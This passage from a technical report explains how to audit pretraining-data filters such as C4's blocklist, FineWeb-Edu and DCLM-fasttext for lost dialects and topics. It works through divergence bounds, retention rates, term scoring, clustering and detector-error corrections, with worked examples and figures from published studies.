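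Xie and colleagues selected 25 million of the Pile's 1.6 billion examples by several methods, including DSIR and a random draw. Every such selection has a document-level divergence of ln 64, or 4.16 nats, because the measure depends only on how many documents a method removes. It therefore cannot distinguish DSIR's targeted selection from the random draw.

N-gram frequencies do distinguish the two selections, but their KL divergence cannot exceed the document-level value of ln(1/s). Under the data-processing inequality, applying the same operation to two distributions never increases the KL divergence between them. Here, the operation is picking a document and then picking one of its n-grams at random. The n-gram divergence reaches ln(1/s) only if the removed documents share no n-grams with the kept ones.

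The theorem requires both calculations to weight documents in the same way. Ordinary word counts give a long document more weight than a short one, so the relevant s is the share of running words that the filter keeps. This can differ greatly from the share of documents kept, as it does for C4. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports C4's document and token counts before and after its blocklist was applied.

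| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, uncleaned | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Cleaned, without the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Cleaned, with the blocklist | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged 1,400 tokens and the kept pages 427, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. The maximum possible divergence is therefore 0.079 nats if every document counts equally and 0.238 nats if every token does. An auditor who computed the divergence from ordinary word counts could get a value above 0.079 and wrongly conclude that it exceeded the maximum.

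### Shared vocabulary

The removed category shares no documents with the rest of the pool, as assumed so far, but it does share words. A dangerous technical document in English consists mostly of ordinary words such as "the", "with" and "temperature", which remain frequent in the kept set after the document is removed.

Suppose a hazardous category supplies 0.1% of the pool's running words. Technical terms make up 5% of the words in that category and 0.05% of the words in all other text. The remaining words have the same relative frequencies everywhere. Removing the category lowers the combined frequency of the technical terms from 0.05495% to 0.05%. KL(Q‖P) is then 0.0000023 nats, less than 1/400 of the ceiling of 0.001.

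*On f-Divergences* (2018) gives the general law. If every word in the category also occurs elsewhere, then for small e

KL(Q‖P) ≈ ½ e² χ²(C‖R), where χ²(C‖R) = Σ [C(w) − R(w)]²/R(w).

Here C and R are the word distributions of the category and of all other text. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how distinctive the category's vocabulary is. In the example it is 4.9, and the formula gives 0.0000025 nats, close to the exact value. Because the formula squares the category's share of the text, a category ten times rarer produces a divergence a hundred times smaller. If the category shared no vocabulary with the other text, the divergence would be only ten times smaller. For Jensen-Shannon divergence, the factor ½ becomes ⅛.

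The law holds for both directions of KL divergence. When all the category's words also occur elsewhere, KL(P‖Q) is therefore just as small as KL(Q‖P), without the infinite value that might have revealed the loss.

Words found only in the lost category are more informative, because their contribution to the divergence is proportional to e rather than e². If one in a thousand of the category's running words occurred nowhere else, their disappearance would add about 0.000001 nats to the divergence in the example, increasing it by nearly half. Hashing words into 10,000 buckets removes most of this advantage, because a word unique to the category almost certainly shares its bucket with words that survive. The bucket therefore never empties, and its contribution is also proportional to e².

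### The blocklist's effect on one dialect

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) counted documents in African American Language in C4 with and without the blocklist. Their classifier labeled 447,032 documents as African American Language without the blocklist and 280,604 with it. The blocklist removed 37% of these documents, compared with 7.6% of all documents. At the overall rate, it would have removed about 34,000 of them instead of 166,000.

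These counts are based on the classifier's labels. When native speakers read a sample, they found features of African American Language in only 23% to 45% of the texts, depending on the classifier's confidence, so the loss of genuine dialect writing could be higher or lower than 37%. The figures are still a good example of how a divergence responds to a known change in counts.

The group's share of all documents fell from p = 0.1132% to q = 0.0769%. Sorting every document into one of two classes, inside the group or outside it, gives

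KL(Q‖P) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] = −0.000297 + 0.000363 ≈ 0.00007 nats.

The document-level divergence of the whole blocklist is 0.079 nats, about 1,200 times the group's contribution. Even if the blocklist had removed every document in the group, that contribution would have risen only to 0.0011 nats.

The figure of 0.00007 comes from labelled documents. The n-gram frequencies would change much less, because the dialect shares most of its vocabulary with other English. No published value of χ² exists for this case. If it were 4.9, as in the invented example, and the group made up the same share of words as of documents, the shift would add only 0.0000003 nats. That is far below the noise floor for a sample of 100 million n-grams in 10,000 buckets, which is 0.00005 nats, although the figure from labelled documents is above it.

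Whether an auditor could detect such an addition depends on how much the noise varies, not only on its average. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution* (2018) shows that, for large samples, 2n times the measured divergence follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the sample size and k the number of buckets. With 100 million n-grams and 10,000 buckets, the noise has an average of 0.00005 nats and a standard deviation of 0.0000007. Even if the auditor subtracted the average, the dialect's 0.0000003 nats would be less than half a standard deviation. These figures assume independent words, so the real noise is larger.

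The large-sample formula is not badly wrong for smaller samples, at least under independence. *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy* (Agrawal, 2019) proves a bound that holds at any sample size and implies that the average noise never exceeds (k − 1)/n, twice the formula's value.

Counting the whole corpus instead of a sample solves only part of the problem. With all 156 billion tokens, the floor falls to about 0.00000003 nats under the same assumption, and the dialect's contribution would be ten times that. But the measurement also includes the blocklist's other effects on the text, which could amount to as much as 0.238 nats. The auditor would know that the word frequencies had changed but would have no reason to suspect this dialect in particular.

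The same loss is obvious when the divergence is calculated from document labels. With two classes and 365 million documents, the noise floor is 0.0000000014 nats, so the divergence of 0.00007 nats is nearly 50,000 times higher. The same amount of text is missing in both cases, but the n-gram calculation spreads it over 10,000 buckets and adds it to all the other changes.

### Large divergences with declared causes

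A high divergence can also mislead an auditor, because it can come from filtering that is already documented. C4's documentation lists its cleaning rules, which include dropping lines that don't end in a punctuation mark and documents with fewer than five sentences. These rules reduced 1.1 billion documents to 395 million, a document-level divergence of 1.02 nats, about 13 times the blocklist's 0.079. An auditor who investigated only stages above 0.5 nats would examine the documented cleaning but not the blocklist, which removed 37% of the documents labelled as African American Language.

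Deduplication produces a different kind of false alarm. In CuraWeb, removing exact copies left 22% of the documents. This is a divergence of 1.50 nats if each copy counts as a separate document, although at least one copy of every text survived. Deduplication can also change word frequencies a great deal. Suppose half of a pool's running words come from pages that each exist in ten copies, and the other half from pages that exist once. Removing the copies reduces the first group from 50% of the words to 9%. If the two groups had completely different vocabularies, KL(Q‖P) would be 0.39 nats even though no distinct page was lost. The auditor can avoid this by deduplicating the pool in the same way before comparing it with the kept set.

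Quality filtering is harder to allow for because it is meant to change what the text is about. If a classifier keeps a tenth of the pool, the document-level divergence is 2.30 nats whether it keeps a tenth of the pages on overdose treatment or none of them, as long as the total number of kept documents is the same. The n-gram divergence may differ between the two cases, but for a category that makes up 0.1% of the pool, the difference will usually be tiny compared with the declared shift.

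Losing a rare category can even lower the divergence. Suppose a declared preference for informative pages raises the share of health vocabulary from 5% of the pool to 9% of the kept set. With words sorted into health vocabulary and everything else, KL(Q‖P) is 0.0138 nats. If a faulty rule also removes the pages on overdoses and health vocabulary falls back to 8%, the divergence drops to 0.0081 nats, because the fault has partly reversed the declared change. A developer who monitored only the divergence would see the kept set move closer to the pool, even though it had lost its overdose advice.

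A developer can't safely set a limit on total divergence and accept everything beneath it. Any limit that permits the intended filtering will also permit the complete loss of many rare categories. Catching those losses would require a limit so low that it would reject almost every useful filter.

### What aggregate measures are good for

Aggregate measures are still worth computing, mainly because they need little computation. Xie and colleagues timed their method on the Pile and found that estimating the n-gram frequencies took about a minute, using a billion hashed n-grams for the Pile. Nearly all of the remaining 4.4 hours went to scoring individual documents, which an auditor who only wants the divergence can skip. Xie and colleagues estimate that extracting features with a neural network of D parameters takes on the order of D times as much computation, which is a factor of many millions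 even for a small network.

These measures also need no category labels. To count documents by category, an auditor must first choose the categories and then find a classifier that recognises them, and such classifiers can be unreliable, as the one for African American Language shows. N-gram counts depend on normalisation and hashing, but an auditor can use them without first guessing what a filter has damaged. If a broken rule removed half of a category that supplied 20% of the pool and had its own vocabulary, KL(Q‖P) would be 0.028 nats, more than 500 times the noise floor for 100 million n-grams.

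Broad shifts like this affect the resulting models. In their RoBERTa experiments, Xie and colleagues also tested models on tasks other than the one their training text was selected for. With the worst choice of text for each task, the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, was 6% lower on average than with the text selected for that task. On one dataset of news articles, it was 30% lower. They recommend KL reduction as a "sanity check" for new selection methods, which is a reasonable use for a single number.

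*Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* uses a symmetric measure based on KL divergence to compare word frequencies in digitised books from different years. A developer could compare successive releases of a training dataset in the same way, as long as the result does not mainly reflect the sizes of the releases. In *Studying Lexical Dynamics and Language Change via Generalized Entropies*, Koplenig, Wolfer and Müller-Spitzer analysed more than 200 million words from seven decades of a German news magazine and found that nearly all the entropy-based quantities they tested varied strongly with sample size. According to *Information Theory and Language*, they compared the divergences between periods with those between the same texts in random order. The systematic pattern over time appeared to come from the growing amount of text, possibly without any real change in vocabulary.

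A low divergence puts a calculable limit on how much the combined frequency of any group of n-grams can have changed. By Pinsker's inequality, which *On f-Divergences* presents along with several alternatives, total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). If KL(Q‖P) is 0.00005 nats, no group, even one nobody thought to check, can have gained or lost more than 0.5 percentage points of combined frequency.

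The guarantee is stronger for n-grams that disappeared completely. If a group of n-grams has a combined share e of the pool and is absent from the kept set, KL(Q‖P) is at least −ln(1 − e). A divergence of 0.00005 therefore means that no set of n-grams making up more than 0.005% of the pool disappeared completely. In the version of C4 without the blocklist, 0.005% is about 10 million running words. If the auditor counted hashed buckets, both guarantees apply to groups of buckets, not to individual words.

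Neither guarantee covers documents that share their vocabulary with the rest of the pool. A category with the same proportions as the invented hazardous one, in which one word in 20 is a technical term, could make up 0.5% of the pool and disappear entirely without raising the divergence above 0.00005 nats. In C4, that would be about a billion tokens of mostly ordinary English, while the same divergence limits the loss of unique vocabulary to 10 million words.

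The guarantees also weaken quickly as declared filtering becomes stronger. At 2.30 nats, the maximum for a classifier that keeps a tenth of the text, Pinsker's inequality gives a limit above 100 percentage points, which rules out no shift at all. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, a better bound for large divergences, still allows a shift of 95 points. A low n-gram divergence is therefore most informative for a light filter whose developers say it should leave the mix of text almost unchanged. Even then, it can rule out the loss of large categories with distinctive vocabularies, but not the loss of a small dialect or a narrow field of technical knowledge.

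## Which measurements reveal the loss of a particular category?

In C4, the loss of documents labelled as African American Language would barely change n-gram frequencies, but counting the labels reveals it. An auditor who can name a category in advance should therefore count its documents before and after filtering. Finding losses in categories that nobody thought to name requires comparing the removed text with the kept text and looking for the largest differences.

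### Counting a category named in advance

Suppose an auditor draws a million documents at random from a pool, picks out those about drug overdoses and checks which ones the filter kept.

| Category | Documents in sample | Kept | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose pages | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| All other documents | 999,600 | 679,728 | 68% |

Relative retention is 0.30 divided by 0.68, or 0.44, so overdose pages are less than half as likely to survive as other documents. To get a confidence interval, the auditor works with the logarithm of this ratio. If the filter keeps a of the category's n documents and b of the m others, the logarithm has a standard error of

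√(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m),

which is 0.076 here. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.51. If the sample had contained only 20 overdose pages and the filter had kept 6, the estimate would still be 0.44, but the interval would run from 0.23 to 0.86.

The formula fails when no document survives, because 1/a is then infinite, but an exact binomial calculation still gives an upper limit. If the filter removed all 20 pages, the true retention rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. If it removed all 400, the rate could be no higher than 0.7%. These calculations treat documents as independent, but a blocklist of web addresses removes whole websites, so an auditor of such a filter should calculate the interval by resampling entire websites.

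Some audits compare removal rates instead of retention rates, which can make the same loss look much larger or smaller. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites and found that CLD2, a language identification program, was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. At their threshold, it removed only about 5% of all pages. If the two removal rates were 9.6% and 4%, relative retention would be 0.94, a modest loss. By contrast, a filter that keeps 10% of most text but only 1% of one category has removal rates of 90% and 99%, a ratio of just 1.1, while relative retention is 0.1. Audits can avoid this problem by publishing both retention rates.

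Lucy and colleagues took labels for each website's topic, location and owner's occupation from its "about" page, then tested the filters on a different page from the same site. These labels don't depend on the text that the filter scores, but the method only works for sites that describe themselves.

Where a category has a recognisable vocabulary, the auditor can count a term instead of labelling documents. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a term goes with removal:

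PMI = ln[P(term and removed) / (P(term) × P(removed))].

This is the logarithm of the term's removal rate divided by the overall removal rate, which is 32% in the invented sample.

| Term | Documents containing it | Removed | Removal rate | PMI with removal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recipe | 30,000 | 4,800 | 16% | −0.69 |
| overdose | 2,000 | 1,280 | 64% | 0.69 |
| naloxone | 100 | 90 | 90% | 1.03 |
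| a misspelled surname | 2 | 2 | 100% | 1.14 |

Dodge and colleagues applied this measure to C4's blocklist, using 22 search patterns for mentions of gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Counting terms across a whole corpus is now practical. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that counts the documents containing a given word or sequence, and uses it with a companion counting program to analyse more than 35 terabytes of text.

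PMI can rank a term highly on little evidence. In the table, the misspelled surname ranks first because of just two documents. PMI with removal also has an upper limit of −ln P(removed), which is 1.14 here and only 0.11 for a filter that removes 90% of the pool. An auditor of a harsh filter should instead calculate PMI between the term and survival, which has no lower limit and falls steeply as a term disappears.

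### Ranking every term

To find losses in categories that nobody named in advance, an auditor can score every word in the vocabulary and review the highest-scoring words. The best comparison is between the removed set and the kept set, because they do not overlap. The results depend heavily on the scoring method.

*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) shows how common words can distort a comparison of word frequencies, using US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. When words were ranked by the difference between the two parties' relative frequencies, "to" dominated the Democratic list and "the" dominated the Republican one. The frequencies of common words vary most in absolute terms, so these words fill the extremes of the ranking by chance. Deleting them with a standard list would have removed "her", which matters in a debate on abortion, and would have pushed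 up other frequent words such as "Senate".

The next table compares three scores on invented counts from a million words of removed text and a million words of kept text.

| Word | Removed | Kept | Difference per million | Log-likelihood ratio | Log-odds with prior | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 51,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 10.4 | 0.02 | 3.3 |
| naloxone | 60 | 2 | 58 | 68.3 | 3.26 | 4.9 |
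| a serial number | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.2 | 5.30 | 0.6 |

The log-likelihood ratio, G², compares the observed counts O with the counts E expected if the word were equally frequent in both sets:

G² = 2 Σ O ln(O/E).

G² sums over four counts: the occurrences of the word in each set and the occurrences of all other words in each set. It ranks "naloxone" first. But G² measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, so in a corpus of billions of words, even a trivial change in the frequency of "the" gets a very high score.

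The log-odds ratio measures the size of the difference, but it is infinite for the serial number, which never occurs in the kept text. Monroe and colleagues recommend shrinkage, which pulls estimates based on little data towards zero. One common way to do this is a Dirichlet prior, which adds imaginary occurrences to each count. If a word occurs r times in the removed set and k times in the kept set, the two sets contain Nᵣ and Nₖ words, and the prior adds α occurrences of this word and α₀ of all words together, then

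δ = ln[(r + α)/(Nᵣ + α₀ − r − α)] − ln[(k + α)/(Nₖ + α₀ − k − α)].

Dividing δ by its approximate standard error, √[1/(r + α) + 1/(k + α)], gives the z-score. The table uses a prior of 10,000 words, divided in proportion to overall frequency, so "the" gets 505 and "naloxone" gets 0.31. The serial number still has the largest log-odds, but its z-score is negligible. A prior of a million words would cut the log-odds for "naloxone" from 3.26 to 1.01. Auditors looking for rare losses should therefore keep the prior small and publish its size.

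Another approach is to split a divergence into the contributions of individual words. Gallagher, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Word Shift Graphs*, do this with bar charts that show the largest contributions. For Jensen-Shannon divergence with equal weights, a word with frequency p in the pool, q in the kept set and m midway between them contributes

m ln(1/m) − ½[p ln(1/p) + q ln(1/q)].

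A word's contribution is zero when its frequency is the same in the pool and the filtered dataset, and positive otherwise. In the earlier four-word example, "naloxone" contributes 0.0035 of the total 0.0067 nats, or 52%, although it was only 1% of the pool. "Health" contributes 31% and "price" 17%. The lost word therefore ranks first in this breakdown, whereas a breakdown of KL(Q‖P) would omit it.

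In a real vocabulary, many other words can contribute as much to the Jensen-Shannon divergence as a lost word does. If "the" makes up 5% of the pool and its frequency changes by a fiftieth, it contributes as much as the complete loss of a word that occurs seven times in a million. Gallagher and colleagues' charts show the top fifty words and include a small plot of how much of the total difference those words account for. In their comparison of speeches by Lyndon Johnson and George W. Bush, fifty words accounted for little more than a quarter of the variation in sentiment. An auditor should restrict the chart to words that became rarer and read well beyond the first fifty.

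High-ranking words also need checking in context. When Gallagher and colleagues compared the sentiment of the two halves of *Moby Dick*, "coffin" had a large effect, but about a third of its uses were a character's surname. A term list helps auditors choose which removed documents to read, but it will miss documents that share nearly all their vocabulary with the rest of the pool.

### Clusters, topics and formats

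Clustering groups similar documents without predefined categories. Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 documents that C4's blocklist had removed, represented each by its weighted word counts and sorted them into 50 clusters. Only 16 of the clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Clustering only the removed documents shows what kinds of content a filter removed, but not whether it removed an unusual share of any kind. To measure that, the auditor should cluster the whole pool before filtering and calculate a retention rate for each cluster.

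A small category may never get a cluster of its own. With 50 clusters, the average one holds 2% of the documents, so a category that makes up 0.05% will probably end up inside a larger cluster. Clusters also tend to follow topic more than format. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) divided 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text into 24 clusters and compared them with labels for each page's topic and its format (such as news article or user review). On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match), the clusters scored 0.46 against topic and 0.13 against format. Using 576 clusters hardly changed either score. If personal accounts are spread over many topics, a filter could remove most of them and leave every cluster looking normal.

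Wettig and colleagues' alternative, WebOrganizer, sorts pages into 24 topics and 24 formats that people defined. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and the team trained two small classifiers to imitate it. They then applied two quality filters, each keeping the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu scores text for educational value, and DCLM-fasttext scores its resemblance to a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. The table gives each category's share of the text. The retention rates are calculated from these rounded shares and an overall rate of 15%.

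| Category | Share before filtering | Share after FineWeb-Edu | Share after DCLM-fasttext | Retention, FineWeb-Edu | Retention, DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health (topic) | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% | 33% | 18% |
| Entertainment (topic) | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 3% | 16% |
| Knowledge articles (format) | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 63% | 29% |
| Comment sections (format) | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 8% | 22% |
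| Creative writing (format) | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 10% | 43% |
| User reviews (format) | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 2% | 9% |

Both filters are described as selecting for quality, and they kept the same amount of text, but one kept nearly three times as much of the comment sections as the other. Readers could not infer this difference from the word "quality" in a dataset's documentation.

A full table of topics and formats would still leave out much of what these filters do. Wettig and colleagues built training sets that matched each filtered set's mix of topics and formats but chose documents at random within each category. These sets reproduced 84% of the FineWeb-Edu filter's average gain on benchmarks but only 35% of DCLM-fasttext's, so most of DCLM-fasttext's benefit came from which documents it chose within categories.

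They also measured perplexity on unfiltered pages held back from training. Higher perplexity means the model predicts text less well. It rose from 12.1 to 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu but only to 12.9 with the matching random selection, so the change in mix accounts for about 30% of the rise. The rest came from selection within the categories, which a retention table of this kind can't show.

### Classifiers and embeddings

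An auditor can also train a classifier to tell removed documents from kept ones and test it on documents it has not seen. Monroe and colleagues object to using classifiers to find partisan words, because a senator's party influences their word choice, while a classifier models party as depending on words. This objection is weaker here because a document's text does determine whether a filter removes it.

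A classifier that predicts removal accurately may have learned only the developer's declared rules. The auditor can allow for these by matching removed and kept documents on the declared criteria, such as length and topic, before training. If the classifier can still separate them, something undeclared may be affecting removal. Lucy and colleagues used regression for a similar purpose. Nearly 30% of the Eastern Asian websites in their data belonged to a single low-scoring topic about equipment, which could have explained why filters removed so many of these pages. But when they controlled for topic and page length, Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent on all the language identification systems.

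Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the loss of a rare category. If the lost category makes up 0.05% of the test documents, a classifier that learns to recognise it perfectly gains at most 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. The auditor should instead read the documents that the classifier scores as most likely to have been removed, and group them by similarity.

Recall measures based on text embeddings are designed to detect content with no surviving equivalent. Researchers developed them for image generators, which may produce realistic pictures but omit whole kinds of subject. For a filtered dataset, the auditor converts samples of the pool and the kept set into embeddings, so that documents with similar meanings lie close together. The auditor then draws a sphere around each kept document that just reaches, say, its fifth-nearest kept neighbour. Recall is the share of pool documents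 that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Swapping the two samples gives precision, the share of kept documents that fall inside spheres drawn around pool documents.

Low recall indicates missing content, and low precision indicates added content. If a filter only deletes documents, precision should be close to 1. If precision is low, the developer may have rewritten documents or added synthetic ones, or the two samples may have gone through different text extractors. Jensen-Shannon divergence would rise in all these cases, so it can't distinguish them.

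Recall is still an average, and losing 0.05% of the pool can lower it by at most 0.05 percentage points. It also doesn't measure how much text on a subject remains. If a filter removes 99% of the pages on overdoses, the remaining pages lie far apart, so their spheres are large and may still cover the whole subject. The auditor should calculate recall for the removed documents alone, read the ones that no sphere covers, and compare the result with random removal of the same amount of text. An embedding model that places a dialect sentence beside its standard English translation would also hide the loss of the dialect.

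### When the detector is wrong

Most of these measurements depend on a detector, a program that decides which documents belong to a category. The detector's errors can hide a total loss. Suppose a category makes up 0.05% of a pool of a million documents, and the filter removes the entire category and nothing else. The detector has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it finds 80% of the true members, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of all other documents.

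| | True members | Members flagged | Other documents flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 500 | 400 | about 1,000 | about 1,400 |
| Kept set | 0 | 0 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

The auditor sees the number of flagged documents fall from about 1,400 to 1,000 and calculates a retention rate of 71%. The true rate is zero. Only 29% of the flagged documents in the pool were genuine, and the filter removed all of them. The rest were false positives, which the filter was not designed to remove. In general, the measured rate is an average of the category's true retention rate and the false positives' retention rate, weighted by the number of each in the pool.

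Detectors have been used on categories this rare. Using a model trained on 60 million tweets, Dodge and colleagues classified 0.07% of the documents in C4 as African American English. A false-positive rate of 0.05% would account for about 70% of those labels. On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, Wettig and colleagues' topic classifier agreed with it 93.5% of the time, but their format classifier's accuracy fell to 80.5% on its worst category.

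If the auditor knows the detector's error rates, a formula can correct the count:

true members = (flagged − f × N)/(s − f),

where N is the number of documents, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. In the example this gives 500 members in the pool and none in the kept set. The correction is fragile, however. If the real false-positive rate were 0.12% and the auditor used 0.1%, the corrected retention rate would be 33% instead of zero.

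Hand-labelling flagged documents is more reliable. The auditor draws 200 at random from the 1,000 flagged documents in the kept set and 200 from the 400 in the removed set, and reads them without knowing which set they came from. In the example, none of the 200 kept documents is genuine and all 200 removed documents are, so the corrected retention rate is 0/(0 + 400), or zero. However, finding none in the kept sample is also consistent with up to 1.5% of the 1,000 being genuine, or 15 documents, so the true rate could be as high as about 4%.

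This correction assumes that the detector misses the same share of members in both sets, which may not be true, especially if the detector and the filter rely on the same words. Suppose the filter keeps half of a category and the detector finds 90% of the removed members but only 60% of the kept ones. Even with every false positive discarded, the estimated share kept is 40% instead of 50%. To check for this, the auditor has to look for members among the documents the detector didn't flag, preferably with a second detector that works differently.

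### Thousands of categories and their intersections

An auditor who tests enough categories will find apparent losses by chance. Lucy and colleagues examined 780 social roles, such as jeweller or missionary, under ten filters. Testing each of the 7,800 pairs of role and filter separately at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 390 false alarms even if no filter favoured any role.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which makes even one false alarm unlikely but also misses real losses. For a vocabulary of a million words it requires a z-score of about 5.5, so "naloxone", at 4.9 in the earlier table, would not be flagged. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows a chosen proportion of false alarms, q. It sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest, finds the last rank i at which the p-value is at most i × q/m, and flags everything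 up to that rank. If the tests are independent, on average at most a proportion q of the flagged categories are false alarms.

In counts from an entire corpus, by contrast, almost every difference is statistically significant, so the auditor should also set a minimum size for the loss, for example by flagging only categories whose interval for relative retention lies wholly below 0.5. In either case, chance probably exaggerates the estimated loss in the categories that look worst. The auditor can correct this by choosing categories on one half of the documents and measuring their losses on the other half.

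Some losses appear only where two categories meet. In the next invented example, the filter removes every health page in a forum format.

| | Documents in pool | Kept | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health pages in forums | 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Other health pages | 95,000 | 50,000 | 53% |
| Other forum pages | 45,000 | 25,000 | 56% |
| Everything else | 855,000 | 425,000 | 50% |

The retention rate is 50% for health pages as a whole, for forum pages as a whole, and for the entire pool, so separate tables for topic and format would show nothing wrong. These numbers were chosen to balance exactly, but a real loss could be nearly as hard to see. If the filter kept half of all the other documents, the retention rate would still be 47.5% for health pages and 45% for forum pages.

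A simple check is to compare each intersection's actual retention rate with a prediction, made by multiplying the rates of its two categories and dividing by the overall rate. Here the prediction is 50% and the actual rate is zero. Checking every intersection is difficult because there are so many. WebOrganizer's topics and formats make 576 pairs, and adding the 15 world regions that Lucy and colleagues used would make 8,640 groups, many of them nearly empty. Labelling errors also accumulate. If WebOrganizer's two classifiers err independently, both labels are right on only about 86% of the pages tested. If an auditor already suspects a particular intersection, a search tool such as Elazar and colleagues' can count documents that contain a combination of terms, without using either classifier.

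## Whose English and which topics have filters removed?

The best-known measurements come from Dodge and colleagues, who compared cleaned versions of C4 with and without the blocklist. The list was originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocompletions, where a false match removes only one suggestion, but in C4 a single match removes a whole document.

Largely sexual clusters held 31% of the removed documents in the sample, but the team also found clusters on science, medicine, health, law and politics. Of the identity terms they searched for, those for sexual orientation were most strongly associated with removal, ahead of terms for race and ethnicity. They then read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% and 36% respectively were not offensive or sexual. Several of these wrongly removed documents discussed same-sex marriage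 or dating. Because the sample was small, the margin of error on each figure is at least 11 percentage points.

To measure dialect, Dodge and colleagues used a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had trained on tweets. It links words in the tweets to census data on race and ethnicity for the places where the tweets were posted, and estimates how closely a document matches each of four varieties of English. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents that best matched African American English and 32% of those that best matched Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English and 7.2% for the remaining category. Documents that best matched African American English were therefore about 62% as likely to be kept as those that best matched White-aligned English.

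These rates depend on how well a model trained on tweets works on web pages, which are longer and usually more formal. Deas and colleagues later applied the same model to the same two versions of C4, and their counts give a loss of 37% instead of 42%. Both figures are far above the average for all documents.

The blocklist explains only part of the shortage. African American English makes up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and without the blocklist it would still be only about 0.11%. The crawl, the earlier cleaning rules and the classifier's mistakes must account for the rest. Dodge and colleagues also found that servers in the United States host 51.3% of the pages in C4. India hosts 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. A gap this large suggests that much of the world's English never reached the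 filters, though hosting is a poor guide to authorship because a Nigerian writer may well use an American server.

### African American Language in twelve corpora

Deas and colleagues extended the count to 12 corpora. The table shows some of the results.

| Corpus | Documents labelled African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
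| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama (first version) | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The most lightly filtered corpus, RedPajama-v2, has the highest share, and the most strictly filtered, FineWeb-Edu, has the lowest. The RedPajama-v2 figure is uncertain because it comes from a sample, with a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points, and the document counts published with it give 0.39%.

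Most of these corpora started from different pools, so the differences between them don't measure retention. But Hugging Face made FineWeb-Edu by running an educational-quality classifier over FineWeb, so those two can be compared. Dividing FineWeb-Edu's share of documents labelled African American Language by FineWeb's share gives a relative retention of about 0.03. If the two counts cover comparable releases, these documents were about a thirtieth as likely as others to pass the classifier, a far heavier loss than C4's blocklist caused.

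It is less clear what the labels mean. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers trained in linguistics to judge 1,054 texts from C4. The annotators found features of African American Language in 44.7% of the texts to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave a probability above 0.9. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, which resemble the vocabulary of the tweets but contain no dialect grammar.

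Weighting each band by its number of documents gives an overall confirmation rate of about 42%. But these bands hold only about 60,000 of the 280,604 documents the model labelled in C4. The published rates do not cover most of the labelled documents, which had a probability below 0.5, meaning that the dialect was only the most likely of the four.

Deas and colleagues also used a separate program to count 17 grammatical constructions, and found that the blocklist made every one less frequent. The program detected "zero copula" (as in "he running") more often than any other before filtering, and much less often afterwards. This is better evidence of a real loss than the labels are, because artists' names don't contain these constructions. It isn't conclusive, because the program was not built for web text and could mistake a list of keywords, which also lacks verbs, for zero copula.

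Deas and colleagues also ran 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of African American and White-aligned documents from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen filters gave the African American documents lower average scores. Two of the three exceptions were trained with Wikipedia as the example of good text. That is surprising, because FineWeb's maintainers avoided such classifiers for fear of losing dialects.

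The experiment has some weaknesses. It used documents with a probability of at least 0.8, the range where annotators had confirmed the fewest texts in C4. The African American documents were also shorter, averaging 510 words or tokens against 785, and many filters penalise short text. Finally, a lower average score does not show how many documents a filter would remove at a given threshold.

Deas and colleagues tested the filters on text of known origin: interview transcripts, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest, and 12 scored the tweets above the lyrics. The filters therefore seem to score ordinary speech higher than the genres in which the dialect usually appears online. Transcripts like these are rare on the web, and the team concludes that the choice of sources may affect a corpus more than the choice of filter.

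### Topics, occupations and regions

Word lists and dialect labels cover a small part of what people write about. Lucy and colleagues tested filters on a broader range of topics with AboutMe, their collection of 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves. Five of their ten filters were models that score quality, and four identified English. The last was Gopher's set of rules on the form of a text, which removed the following shares.

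| | Least removed | Most removed | Retention of the second relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law, 19% | Women's fashion, 47% | 0.65 |
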